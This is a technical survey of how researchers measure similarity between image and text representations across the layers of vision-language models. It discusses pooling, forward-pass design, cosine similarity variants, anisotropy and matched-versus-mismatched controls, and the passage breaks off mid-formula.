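# Measuring the similarity of image and text representations across the layers of a model

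## Image and text representations, layer by layer

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and usually outputs text. It converts both kinds of input into vectors (lists of numbers), which a stack of layers changes step by step. To measure how similarly a model represents images and text, researchers give it an image and a description of that image, record the vectors after every layer, and compute a score for how alike they are. Plotting the score against layer number gives a layer-wise curve, which shows at what depth, if any, a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog on a beach" have similar vectors. Researchers also draw this kind of plot for two separate networks, one trained on images and the other on text.

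Much of the shape of a layer-by-layer similarity curve depends on choices made before similarity is calculated. These choices are easier to follow once the setup is clear.

### From pixels to hidden states

Most current VLMs start from a large language model (LLM) first trained on text alone. An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table gives each token a vector of fixed length, and the layers then process the whole sequence of vectors. To handle images, developers add a vision encoder and an adapter in front of the LLM. The pretrained vision encoder cuts the image into patches and outputs one vector per patch. The adapter, often a small network of a few layers, converts each patch vector to the length the LLM uses, and its outputs are the image tokens. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write the input as one sequence, $[p_1, \dots, p_{T_v},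 e_1, \dots, e_{T_t}]$, with the image tokens $p$ first and the text tokens $e$ after them. Both then pass through the same layers with the same weights.

*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) examines PaliGemma, a small VLM that turns a 448 by 448 pixel image into 1,024 image tokens and sends them through 18 layers. But a one-sentence caption adds only perhaps one or two dozen text tokens.

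Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) describe the usual two stages of training in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*. Developers first train only the adapter, then train the LLM as well (and sometimes the vision encoder) on examples of instructions about images. Neither stage has to reward image and text vectors for being close at any particular layer. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* that Gemma 3, the VLM they studied, was trained only to predict the next token. Any similarity between its image and text vectors is therefore a by-product of that training.

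Llama-3.2-Vision keeps the image outside the text sequence and connects it to the text through extra attention layers, so there are no image tokens to follow from layer to layer. "Native" multimodal models such as EVE and SOLO learn image tokens and language together, without attaching a separate vision encoder to a language model. Their image tokens pass through the layers, so image-text similarity can be plotted across them.

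A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer, written $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for position $i$ and layer $\ell$. It has $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width. Each layer has an attention step, in which a token's vector takes in a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which changes each vector on its own. Both steps add their output to the incoming vector rather than replacing it. The hidden state at layer 10 is therefore the input vector plus everything ten layers have added, and hidden states in adjacent layers tend to be similar. In PaliGemma, Shanbhag and colleagues found that the cosine similarity of an image token's hidden states in consecutive layers stays high through layer 10 and drops only to about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15. Measurements taken at adjacent layers are therefore far from independent.

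### One model or two

At a given layer of a VLM, an image token and a text token are each represented by a vector of $d$ numbers. The same weights act on both vectors, so the $i$-th number is the same coordinate in each, and one can subtract the vectors or measure the angle between them.

None of this holds for two separately trained models. Their widths often differ. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), for example, pairs image-only models such as DINOv3 with language models whose widths range from 1,536 to 5,120. Even with equal widths, the angle between a DINOv3 vector and an LLM vector would be meaningless, because the order of the coordinates is arbitrary. One could shuffle it throughout a network, rearranging the weights to match, without changing any output. Researchers can instead compare relations between samples, such as whether two images that lie close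 together in the vision model have captions that lie close together in the language model. They can also fit a map from one space to the other and test it on new pairs.

These indirect comparisons also work inside a single VLM, where they are often better than direct ones. Image and text tokens share coordinates at each layer, so they can be compared directly, but the network may not use those coordinates in the same way for both.

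### Tokens, pooling, captions and layers

An image has hundreds of hidden states per layer and a caption has a handful, but most similarity scores require one vector for each, so the hidden states have to be combined, or pooled. The most common method is to average them, as *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (Shukor and Cord, 2024) does. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) also averages them, after masking out padding and special tokens that carry no content. Averaging weights every patch equally. If a dog on a beach covers 60 of 1,024 patches, it contributes about 6% of the average and the beach contributes most of the rest, even though the caption names the dog first.

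Another option is to take only the last token of the input. In most language models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last token has access to the whole input. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) use this method in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, and so do Palacios and colleagues. However, the model also uses the last token to prepare its answer. When Palacios and colleagues gave LLaVA, a widely used open VLM, multiple-choice questions about images, about 90% of a last token's nearest neighbours at layer 12 belonged to the same class of object. In later layers the figure fell below 40%, because the vectors had regrouped by the letter of the correct option. A drop in last-token similarity near the final layers may therefore reflect only this shift towards preparing the answer.

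Image-only models have a third candidate, the CLS token, an extra token whose vector summarises the whole image. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* compares it with the average over caption tokens. Wybitul and colleagues give more weight to patches that already resemble the target word. This suits their purpose of synthesising an image that matches a word, but it would inflate a similarity score because the weighting favours agreement.

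The next choice is the set of image-caption pairs, which is often WIT, COCO or DOCCI. WIT takes its images and its short, noisy captions from Wikipedia. COCO has concise captions that people wrote for photographs of everyday scenes, and DOCCI has long, detailed captions, also written by people. The choice of dataset can affect the score more than the choice of model. *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment* (2026) reports neighbour agreement between the image model DINOv2 and the text encoder MPNet as 0.224 on COCO and 0.021 on IU X-ray, a set of chest X-rays with their reports. The sets differ in size (2,020 and 644 pairs), which also affects the score, but the gap widens after a correction for chance, to 0.220 against 0.006. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, shortening the captions for the same DOCCI images lowers the scores but leaves the ranking of model pairs largely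 unchanged.

Finally, measuring similarity requires choosing which image layer to compare with which text layer. There is good evidence that image and text tokens at the same layer are at different stages of processing. Krojer and colleagues stored the hidden states of words from almost three million captions at eight layers of an LLM, then found which of them lay closest to each image token. In their OLMo-7B model with the SigLIP encoder, most of the neighbours of image tokens at the input came from layer 8 of the text. In their Qwen2-7B model with SigLIP, image tokens from every layer lay closest to text from layer 16. The vision encoder has already done much of the interpretation by the time the image enters the LLM, while the text enters as raw word vectors. The simplest curve, which compares image and text vectors at the same layer, would therefore give a low value at the input and miss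 the match with later text layers.

The alternative is a heatmap that gives a score for every pair of image and text layers. This is almost unavoidable for two separate models, since they rarely have the same number of layers and "equal" depth has no clear meaning. Earlier work on such pairs mostly published only the highest score. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* shows the full heatmap for DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B on WIT. The highest score, 0.143, is at image layer 21 and text layer 30, and the final layers are never the best match.

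### Joint and separate forward passes

A forward pass is one run of an input through the network. Researchers who study a VLM can put an image and its caption into a single pass, one after the other, or run each in its own pass. This choice changes what the similarity score means.

The reason is causal attention, the rule that each token draws only on earlier ones. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) explain in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* that when the image comes first, as it usually does, the text takes in information from the image at every layer, while the image takes in nothing from the text. By the middle of the network, the caption's vectors contain information copied from the image, so they might resemble the image tokens' vectors even if the caption were gibberish. Comparing the image with wrong captions does not fix this if each wrong caption was processed after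 its own image, because then only the matching caption's vectors contain information copied from the image being compared.

*Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models (2026)* reports that, over one multimodal sequence, the correlation between image and text tokens rises with depth while the correlation among image tokens stays nearly flat. The paper calls the statistic descriptive rather than mechanistic, which seems right, since one-way copying would produce such a rise. Zhu and Wu also separate image and text tokens that come from a joint input. Such curves are evidence about how much information from the image has reached the text tokens, but they cannot establish that the model would produce similar vectors from the image alone and from the words alone.

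Running the image and its caption in separate passes keeps each from affecting the other's hidden states, and it takes little extra compute. Under strict causal attention, an image's hidden states are the same whether or not a caption follows, so only the caption needs its own pass. *What's in the Image?* (2024) makes the same point about text that the model generates after the image. Text placed before the image does change the image's hidden states, so it has to stay constant. Liu and colleagues use such prefixes deliberately to improve those states. Not every VLM has a strictly causal mask. In PaliGemma, Shanbhag and colleagues measured a small but nonzero amount of attention from image tokens to text tokens, which would be impossible if the image came first and the mask were fully causal.

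Palacios and colleagues run two prompts in separate passes. One contains an image and a question, and the other replaces the image with a caption, so the text representations can't copy from the image. A smaller problem is that the last token attends to the same question in both prompts, so some of the agreement may come from the question.

### What a curve should answer

The question is at which layers an image's representation is closer to that of its own caption than to those of other captions, when the model processes the image and each caption separately. The comparison with other captions is essential because, as Wu and colleagues note, absolute similarities in high-dimensional spaces are hard to interpret. They therefore test whether matched pairs (an image and its own caption) have higher similarity than mismatched pairs (an image and another image's caption).

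Published studies disagree about which layers represent images and text most similarly. Palacios and colleagues find the strongest agreement in the intermediate layers. Zhu and Wu find that in VLMs with an attached vision encoder, similarity starts fairly high, falls in the intermediate layers and recovers later. Wybitul and colleagues argue that many concepts are meaningfully aligned from layer 1, contrary to earlier work that placed alignment in the middle to late layers. Differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement, since Palacios's group and Zhu and Wu both tested a version of the same VLM, Cambrian. The two groups used different tokens, passes and scores, which very likely contributed.

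Direct comparisons are complicated by the modality gap, the separation between the regions that image and text vectors occupy. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, first described it in CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give an image and its caption a high cosine similarity. They defined the gap as the difference between the average image vector and the average text vector. On 5,000 COCO pairs, its length was 0.82, where every individual vector has length 1. Networks with random weights already show a gap, because each encoder's outputs fall within a different narrow cone. Researchers still disagree about why training doesn't close it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists explanations including the training objective itself, insufficient training, and captions that omit much of the image. Shukor and Cord also found separate cones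 for image and text tokens inside LLMs. Images can still be matched correctly to captions despite the gap, because each image can be nearer to its own caption than to any other caption even when all the images are far from all the text.

Most published curves use one of four scores. Cosine similarity measures the angle between an image vector and a text vector, so the two must share coordinates. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) centres the table of similarities among the images and the table of similarities among the captions, then scores how well they agree from 0 to 1. The version of mutual nearest neighbours in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds each sample's closest neighbours separately among the images and among the texts, then counts how many are the same. Linear predictivity measures how accurately a linear map, fitted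 on some pairs, predicts one representation from the other on held-out pairs. It can differ by direction, so *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) plots language-to-vision and vision-to-language alignment separately.

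## Cosine similarity between image and text vectors

Cosine similarity is the simplest of the four scores, and the only one that sets an image vector directly against a text vector. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of $d$ numbers each, it is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Two random directions in $d = 4{,}000$ dimensions are almost always close to a right angle, because their cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore very unlikely between random directions, but hidden states are far from random, and unrelated ones often have much higher cosines than that.

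Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, so their lengths don't affect the score. This is useful in a VLM, where image token vectors can be many times longer than text token vectors.

Cosine similarity depends on where the origin lies. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding 10 to every coordinate gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have a cosine of 0.995, although the distance between them does not change. Hidden states usually contain such an offset, a mean vector that many tokens share.

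Cosine similarity also depends on the coordinates. Rotating both vectors together leaves it unchanged, but rotating only one of them changes it, and so does stretching a single coordinate. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) trained nine-layer networks on handwritten digits, with and without residual connections (which add each layer's input to its output). With the connections, the cosine between each layer and the last followed the same trend as CKA, which rotation does not affect. Without them, the two scores disagreed, very likely because each layer could rotate its features. Since a VLM may also use its shared coordinates differently for images and for text, a low cosine is weak evidence that two representations differ in content.

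### From many tokens to one number

Comparing every image token $p_1,\dots,p_{N_p}$ with every caption token $t_1,\dots,t_{N_t}$ gives $N_p \times N_t$ cosines. There are several ways to reduce these to a single number, and the names for these methods below come from Shukor and Cord.

| Variant | Calculation for one image and its caption | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| SimAvg | $\cos(\hat p,\hat t)$, where $\hat p$ and $\hat t$ are the average image and text tokens | The overall direction of each set; long tokens weigh most |
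| AvgSim | Mean of $\cos(p_i,t_j)$ over all pairs | Every pair equally, including background patches and words like "the" |
| MaxSim | Largest $\cos(p_i,t_j)$ | The single best match |
| MedSim | Median of $\cos(p_i,t_j)$ | The typical pair; a few extreme tokens barely affect it |
| MinSim | Smallest $\cos(p_i,t_j)$ | The single worst match |

SimAvg and AvgSim sound interchangeable, but they can differ a great deal. Suppose that every token has length 1. The dot product of the two average vectors is then exactly the mean pairwise cosine, but SimAvg goes on to divide by the lengths of those averages:

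$$\text{SimAvg}=\frac{\text{AvgSim}}{\|\hat p\|\,\|\hat t\|}.$$

An average of unit vectors is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way. If the mean pairwise cosine between image and text tokens is 0.1 and the two averages have lengths 0.5 and 0.4, SimAvg is 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5. SimAvg can therefore rise from one layer to the next because the image tokens have spread apart, even if no image token has moved closer to any word. In practice, token vectors also differ in length, and one that is ten times longer than its neighbours has ten times their weight in the average.

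A different weakness of MaxSim is that it grows with the number of pairs. If all vectors are random and the caption has 15 tokens, the expected maximum in 4,000 dimensions is about 0.04 for an image of 10 tokens and 0.06 for one of 1,024 tokens, a negligible difference. But if the vectors effectively vary in only 50 dimensions, which is more like hidden states that cluster in a few directions, the values are roughly 0.37 and 0.53. It is therefore risky to compare MaxSim between models that use different numbers of image tokens.

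Plotting the median with the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the values, often helps because an average alone can hide how the values are distributed. Krojer and colleagues measured the cosine between each image token and its closest text neighbour at layer 16. When they paired Llama3-8B or Qwen2-7B with the CLIP encoder, the values formed two groups, one around 0.15–0.2 and the other around 0.35–0.4. The mean falls between these groups and describes few of the tokens. Krojer and colleagues suggest that the higher group may be patches of salient objects and the lower one background. Models with the SigLIP encoder mostly had a single peak.

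Averaging over tokens can also obscure a single informative one. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) finds that in the native multimodal models Chameleon and Emu3, the token marking the end of the image carries the richest visual content. The paper measures neighbourhood overlap rather than cosine similarity.

### Separate cones, and a rise with depth

Much of the current interpretation of how cosine similarity changes across layers comes from Shukor and Cord's *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024). Its numbers come from an older generation of VLMs, with language models of up to about 7 billion parameters.

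In most of their models, Shukor and Cord froze both the language model and the encoder and trained only the mapping module between them, which serves as the adapter. The main analysis uses the language model Vicuna-v1.5-7B in two setups. In the single-task setup, they trained a separate mapping module for each dataset of images, video or audio, using encoders trained without text. A small transformer with ten learned query vectors condensed each input before it entered the language model. In the multitask setup, they trained one module on many datasets, as in LLaVA-1.5, and compared the original LLaVA-1.5 with three variants. They froze the language model in all three variants and skipped the pretraining of the mapping module in two. One of those two, LLaVA-1.5-4, also used the small transformer. They focused on LLaVA-1.5-4 because it most resembles the single-task models.

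Cosines measured with SimAvg were high among text tokens from different datasets and high among image tokens, but low between text and image tokens. Text and image tokens each occupy a narrow cone, and the two cones point in different directions. Video and audio tokens seem to have their own cones. The cosine between text and non-text tokens was around 0.1 in the single-task Vicuna model and 0.15 in LLaVA-1.5-4.

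Those figures describe the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds. Shukor and Cord also measured the vectors inside each layer, before the addition, and found much higher similarities of up to 0.45 and 0.58 for the same two models. The similarity was highest just after the attention step. They interpret the layers as "steering blocks" that move the two cones closer together while keeping them distinct. They may be right, but attention could also produce high similarity regardless of what the image shows. It outputs a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, so image and text tokens that attend heavily to the same earlier token, often the first one in the sequence, will receive similar outputs.

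The curve over depth uses MaxSim, the similarity of the best-matching pair of tokens, instead of SimAvg. This similarity increased through the network, especially in the middle layers, and was highest in the deep layers. The paper calls this the implicit multimodal alignment effect, "implicit" because no training objective includes it. The text follows the image in one sequence, so some of the increase could come from text tokens copying information from the image. The paper also doesn't compare this curve with one for images paired with the wrong captions.

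In their most ambitious claim, Shukor and Cord propose image-text cosine similarity as a possible proxy for model performance. Across successive checkpoints of LLaVA-1.5-4, and across the LLaVA-1.5 variants, higher similarity went with better scores on several benchmarks. It also went with fewer hallucinations (mentions of objects that are not in the image) on the POPE and COCO tests, and they name poor alignment as a main cause of hallucination.

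The correlation does not support the causal claim, because almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with performance across the checkpoints of one run. In the single-task models, image tokens also grew much longer during training, but this is not evidence that longer tokens prevent hallucination. The comparison between variants has a similar problem, since they differ in how much pretraining they had and which parts were trainable, and either difference could improve both the cosine similarity and the benchmark scores. Testing the claim would require changing the similarity while holding the training fixed.

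### Which of these findings depend on the variant

In an appendix, Shukor and Cord repeated the measurements with all five variants. Similarity rose with depth under SimAvg, MedSim and MaxSim. In the single-task models, however, it did not rise under AvgSim or MinSim, so the average image-text pair in those models did not become more similar with depth. They conclude that not all image tokens are, or should be, aligned with text.

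The printed formula for AvgSim divides the sum of the pairwise cosines by $N_p+N_t$, whereas a mean requires dividing by $N_p N_t$. For 10 image tokens and 15 text tokens, this would inflate the score sixfold. It may be only a misprint. If it isn't, it would affect comparisons between datasets with captions of different lengths, but it cannot explain the missing rise, because the factor is the same at every layer.

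The cones also depend on the similarity variant. They are less marked with MedSim, so Shukor and Cord infer that not all tokens drive the effect. They found that a few tokens in the single-task models have vectors enormously longer than the median, and these tokens may be responsible. They are mostly start tokens and tokens that separate parts of the text, and the extremes are larger for image, video and audio tokens than for text. Such lengths usually come from spikes in a few coordinates. Because these tokens dominate an average vector, a SimAvg curve for these models may largely reflect the directions of a few tokens. In the LLaVA variants, the massive tokens are mainly in the system message, a fixed instruction before the input that Shukor and Cord excluded from the analysis.

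The LLaVA results are therefore safer to rely on. The study still used SimAvg as its default throughout, because it is much faster to compute when an image has hundreds of tokens.

### Low cosines at the input, high cosines at the output

More recent measurements also show that image and text tokens start out nearly orthogonal. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, measured cosine similarity at the embedding layer, where tokens enter the language model and have not yet interacted. For each of 16 combinations of model and dataset, they sampled 200 examples and took one image token and one caption token from each. The mean cosine was 0.020 across modalities and 0.213 within a modality. The within-modality figure is the average of 0.325 between image tokens and 0.101 between caption tokens.

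Hua and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that draws one flat boundary through the space, to tell image tokens from caption tokens. Its accuracy was 0.999 on held-out tokens. The held-out test is essential because, with 400 tokens in a space that typically has thousands of dimensions, a linear boundary can fit almost any labelling of the training examples. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to 0.491, about chance.

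*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) measures the cosine similarity across the layers of one large model, in which a trained adapter feeds image tokens to a frozen language model. On 18 COCO images, the cosine between the mean image token and the mean text token starts near zero, reaches 0.46 by layer 12 and ends at 0.91 at layer 77, the last. A projection of the individual tokens at layer 77 still shows two groups that overlap a little but remain largely separable, so the high cosine between the means does not establish that the model has translated the images into text.

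The mean image and text vectors can have a high cosine similarity even when a classifier accurately separates the two groups, because the cosine reflects what the groups share and the classifier needs only one direction in which they differ. Neither measurement depends on whether a given image resembles its own caption. A network that added the same large vector to every token would produce the same rise in cosine similarity.

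CLIP's image and text encoders have different widths (768 and 512 in CLIP-B/32, the version Jiang and colleagues used), so their hidden states have no common coordinates. Jiang and colleagues therefore applied CLIP's two final projections, which map both to 512 dimensions, to every hidden layer. They used small photographs from the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 and text of the form "This is a photo of a {label}". The cosine between a hidden layer of one encoder and the last layer of the other rose steadily with depth, but even between the two final layers it was well below 1.

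Cosine similarity should be expected to rise across the layers. Training pulls the two encoders' final outputs together, and each layer of an encoder is closer to its own final layer than the previous layer is, so it also tends to be closer to the other encoder's final layer. Training also fitted the projections only to the last layer, so a low value at layer 3 might mean that image and text have little in common there, or just that the projection works poorly on that layer.

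### Why consecutive layers look alike

Cosine similarity can also compare a token's vector at one layer with its vector at the next. Shanbhag and colleagues measured this for PaliGemma's image tokens and found high values in the early layers. Based on this and other tests, they concluded that the model does little processing of its visual representations until late in the network.

The arithmetic of the residual stream makes a high value likely regardless of what the layers compute. The next hidden state is $h+u$, where $u$ is the layer's update. If $u$ is $r$ times as long as $h$, with $r$ below 1, then

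$$\cos(h,\,h+u)\ \ge\ \sqrt{1-r^2},$$

whichever direction $u$ takes. An update a fifth as long as the hidden state cannot lower the cosine below 0.98. PaliGemma's later drop to about 0.91 implies a typical update at least 41% as long as the hidden state, which is a considerable change. Jiang and colleagues found this pattern in an image classifier: most samples had high cosines between adjacent layers, and the incoming vector was much longer than what the layer added.

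Small changes between consecutive layers can also add up. If a vector of length 1 receives 16 successive updates, each of length 0.3 and at right angles to the original vector and all earlier updates, every consecutive cosine is above 0.95, but the cosine between the first and last vectors is only 0.64. Plotting the cosine between each layer and the first would show this drift, which a plot of consecutive cosines hides.

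The size of an update also doesn't indicate its importance. If all image tokens share a large common component, the part that distinguishes a dog from a cat may be a small fraction of the vector, and a layer could change that part completely while the cosine stays at 0.99.

An intervention by Shanbhag and colleagues provides better evidence. They saved hidden states from layers 2–4 and used them to overwrite those in layers 15–17, near the end of the network. They measured the change in the model's output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the predicted probabilities stay the same. The mean divergence was 0.20 when they overwrote the image tokens and 34.23 when they overwrote the text tokens. The small effect for image tokens might mean that the late layers can use early image states. It might also mean that the model has already extracted the relevant information from the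 image tokens, since at that depth they can affect the answer only through attention in the few remaining layers. Overwriting image tokens in the middle layers had a larger effect, 0.89, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

### Matched minus mismatched pairs

What all these raw curves lack is a comparison with the wrong caption. Let $x_i^{(\ell)}$ be the pooled vector of image $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $y_i^{(\ell)}$ that of its caption. The control subtracts the average cosine of mismatched pairs from that of matched pairs:

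$$\Delta^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos\!\big(x_i^{(\ell)},y_i^{(\ell)}\big)-\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos\!\big(x_i^{(\ell)},y_j^{(\ell)}\big).$$

Both terms use the same images and captions, so caption length, writing style and the general separation of the two cones affect them equally. If $\Delta$ is near zero, the cosine carries no information about which caption belongs to which image, even if its raw value is 0.9.

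Studies of multilingual models use the same subtraction. For each layer, *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) plots the mean cosine between sentences and their translations minus the mean cosine between unrelated sentences in the same two languages. The difference is largest in the middle layers, which the paper presents as a sign that the languages share a space of meanings there.

For images, Wybitul and colleagues show why comparing against mismatched pairs is worth the small extra effort. In Gemma 3 4B, the absolute cosines between words and images vary so erratically from layer to layer that a raw curve would be nearly unreadable. Words matched with the right images nevertheless scored reliably higher than mismatched ones in the early and late layers (p < 0.01). Their method of synthesising an image from a word's representation worked in exactly those layers, which gives the result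 some independent support. In a second model, InternVL, the synthesis worked in every layer. Words and images may still be related in Gemma's middle layers, where the synthesis failed, but in a way that the shared coordinates do not capture.

The difference $\Delta$ between the matched and mismatched cosines also depends on the size of any part that all the vectors share. Suppose that every image and text vector is the sum of a common part of length $m$ and a content part of length 1 at right angles to it. If the content parts have a cosine of $s$ for matched pairs and 0 for mismatched pairs, then $\Delta = s/(m^2+1)$. With $s=0.5$, $\Delta$ is 0.5 when there is no common part and 0.05 when $m=3$, although the content agrees equally well in both cases. $\Delta$ can therefore fall between two layers just because the common part grows. Dividing $\Delta$ by the standard deviation of the mismatched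 cosines largely corrects for this, as does counting how often an image's own caption has the highest cosine of all the captions.

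## How mean vectors distort cosine similarity

Hidden states in trained networks normally have a large common part. They tend to cluster in a few directions, so even unrelated states have a high cosine similarity. Researchers call this concentration anisotropy. In an isotropic space, vectors point equally often in every direction. Researchers usually measure anisotropy by the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen vectors, which is about 0 in an isotropic space and approaches 1 as the vectors concentrate in a narrow cone.

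This average depends only on a mean vector. Scale $n$ vectors to length 1, call them $u_1,\dots,u_n$, and let $\bar u$ be their mean. Then

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j u_i\cdot u_j=\|\bar u\|^2 .$$

The sum includes each vector's cosine with itself, which hardly matters when $n$ is large. If the average cosine is 0.6, the mean of the unit vectors has a length of about 0.77. As with AvgSim for tokens, the average cosine over every combination of an image and a caption is $\bar u_x\cdot\bar u_y$, the dot product of the two means, so shuffling the captions does not change it.

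An average cosine of 0 does not guarantee isotropy. If half the vectors point one way and half the opposite way, their average cosine is 0 even though they all lie on a single line.

### Anisotropy in text, speech and vision

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy as the average cosine between random words at each layer of the early language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, this average was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 at the last layer, layer 12. Upper layers were generally more anisotropic in ELMo and BERT too, although BERT's second-to-last layer was more anisotropic than its last.

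Ethayarajh measured how much a word's vector depends on the sentence around it by averaging the cosine between occurrences of the same word in different sentences. A high average suggests that context has little effect only if random pairs of words have a lower average. If random pairs average 0.99, a same-word average of 0.95 means that context has a large effect, because occurrences of the same word are less alike than unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-pair average. After this correction, the similarity between occurrences of the same word fell with depth in all three models.

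One early explanation for anisotropy was that language models have many rare or unused tokens in their vocabulary, and training repeatedly pushes the vectors of these tokens in the same direction. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested this explanation on models without such a vocabulary. Models that read characters or bytes were also clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. In three families of speech models, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most vision transformers were anisotropic in some layers, but MiT appeared isotropic and ViT had low average cosines throughout. Most convolutional networks, an older type of image model without attention, were close to isotropic.

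Godey and colleagues also added the same vector to every input of an untrained transformer block. The outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs, regardless of the added vector's length. If many layers each have this effect, part of the rise in cosine with depth may not require learning.

They also tested whether anisotropy increases with the length of the mean hidden state across layers. It did in many models, but GPT-2, HuBERT and some others showed no significant correlation. This is consistent with the formula above, which applies to vectors scaled to length 1. The raw mean can grow just because all hidden states become longer, which doesn't change their cosines.

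Anisotropy is not necessarily a defect. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that full isotropy can be incompatible with grouping vectors into clusters, and that some training methods work better when they keep or increase anisotropy. A network may well need its large mean vector, but that vector still distorts comparisons between images and captions.

### Splitting each vector into a mean and a content part

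Write the pooled vector of image $i$ at some layer as $x_i=m_x+a_i$, where $m_x$ is the mean of all the image vectors and $a_i$ is the content part, which distinguishes this image from the others. Write the vector of caption $j$ as $y_j=m_y+b_j$ in the same way. Their dot product has four terms:

$$x_i\cdot y_j=m_x\cdot m_y+m_x\cdot b_j+a_i\cdot m_y+a_i\cdot b_j .$$

Only $a_i\cdot b_j$ depends on whether the image and caption belong together. The term $m_x\cdot m_y$ is the same for every pair, while $m_x\cdot b_j$ depends only on the caption and $a_i\cdot m_y$ only on the image. The last two terms are zero if the content parts are at right angles to both means.

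Suppose that they are, that each mean has a squared length of 9, and that each content part has length 1. Every vector then has a squared length of 10, so

$$\cos(x_i,y_j)=\frac{m_x\cdot m_y+a_i\cdot b_j}{10}.$$

Suppose the content parts have a dot product of 0.3 for matched pairs and 0 for mismatched pairs. If images and captions have the same mean, the cosine is 0.93 for matched pairs and 0.90 for mismatched pairs. If the two means are at right angles, the cosines are 0.03 for matched pairs and 0 for mismatched pairs. Subtracting each modality's mean leaves only the content parts, so the cosines become 0.3 and 0 in both cases.

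The images and captions agree equally well throughout, so it would be wrong to conclude from a value of 0.93 that the network represents them almost identically, or from a value of 0.03 that it represents them as unrelated. A mean of this size is not extreme, since it produces an average cosine of 0.9 within each modality, which is between the values for GPT-2's middle and last layers.

The assumption that content is orthogonal to the means is only roughly true. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) examined CLIP and three other models with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each vector as a sum of a few learned directions. Many of those directions were almost, but not completely, orthogonal to the subspace that encodes modality. Even a small overlap may matter when the mean is large. In the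 example above, a caption whose content part extends just 0.1 along the image mean, which has length 3, gains 0.3 in its dot product with every image, as much as the correct caption gains from matching.

In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) prove when removing the modality part of an image vector changes the ranking of captions. They treat the image vector as the sum of a modality part and a content part, and assume that all candidate caption vectors have length 1. If the modality part has the same dot product with every caption vector, removing it leaves the ranking unchanged. Removing it reverses the order of two captions only if the content part has a larger dot product with one, the modality part has a larger dot product with the other, and the difference is greater for the modality part.

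### How a curve can rise while the agreement stays constant

We now keep the content parts fixed and change only the angle between the two means from layer to layer, using the lengths and dot products from the example.

| Angle between the means | Matched pairs | Mismatched pairs | Matched pairs after centring each modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 60° | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
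| 30° | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| 0° | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

If the layers went through these angles in order, the raw curve for matched pairs would rise as if image and text were gradually merging, even though the network had become no better at relating an image to its own caption. A falling curve can mislead in the same way if the angle between the means grows.

Something like this probably happens in real VLMs, where image and text tokens start out nearly orthogonal. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) projects image and text hidden states at each layer onto three directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In VLMs that place image tokens in the text sequence, the two modalities form separate cones in the middle layers and merge by the final layers. In two other designs,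 which feed image information into individual layers, the modalities stay separate throughout.

The paper concludes that image tokens converge towards the language space. But a three-dimensional projection mostly shows where most of each group lies, and it would look the same if the two means turned towards each other. In the very large VLM, the mean image and text tokens reach a cosine similarity of 0.91 at the last layer, which also fits this explanation.

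Measures of the modality gap at each layer have the same limitation. *MaLoRA* (2025) uses the key vectors, which the attention step compares with other tokens' queries to decide how much attention each token receives. It scales them to length 1, averages them separately over image tokens and text tokens, and takes the distance $G$ between the two averages. Expanding the square gives

$$G^2=\|\bar u_x\|^2+\|\bar u_y\|^2-2\,\bar u_x\cdot\bar u_y ,$$

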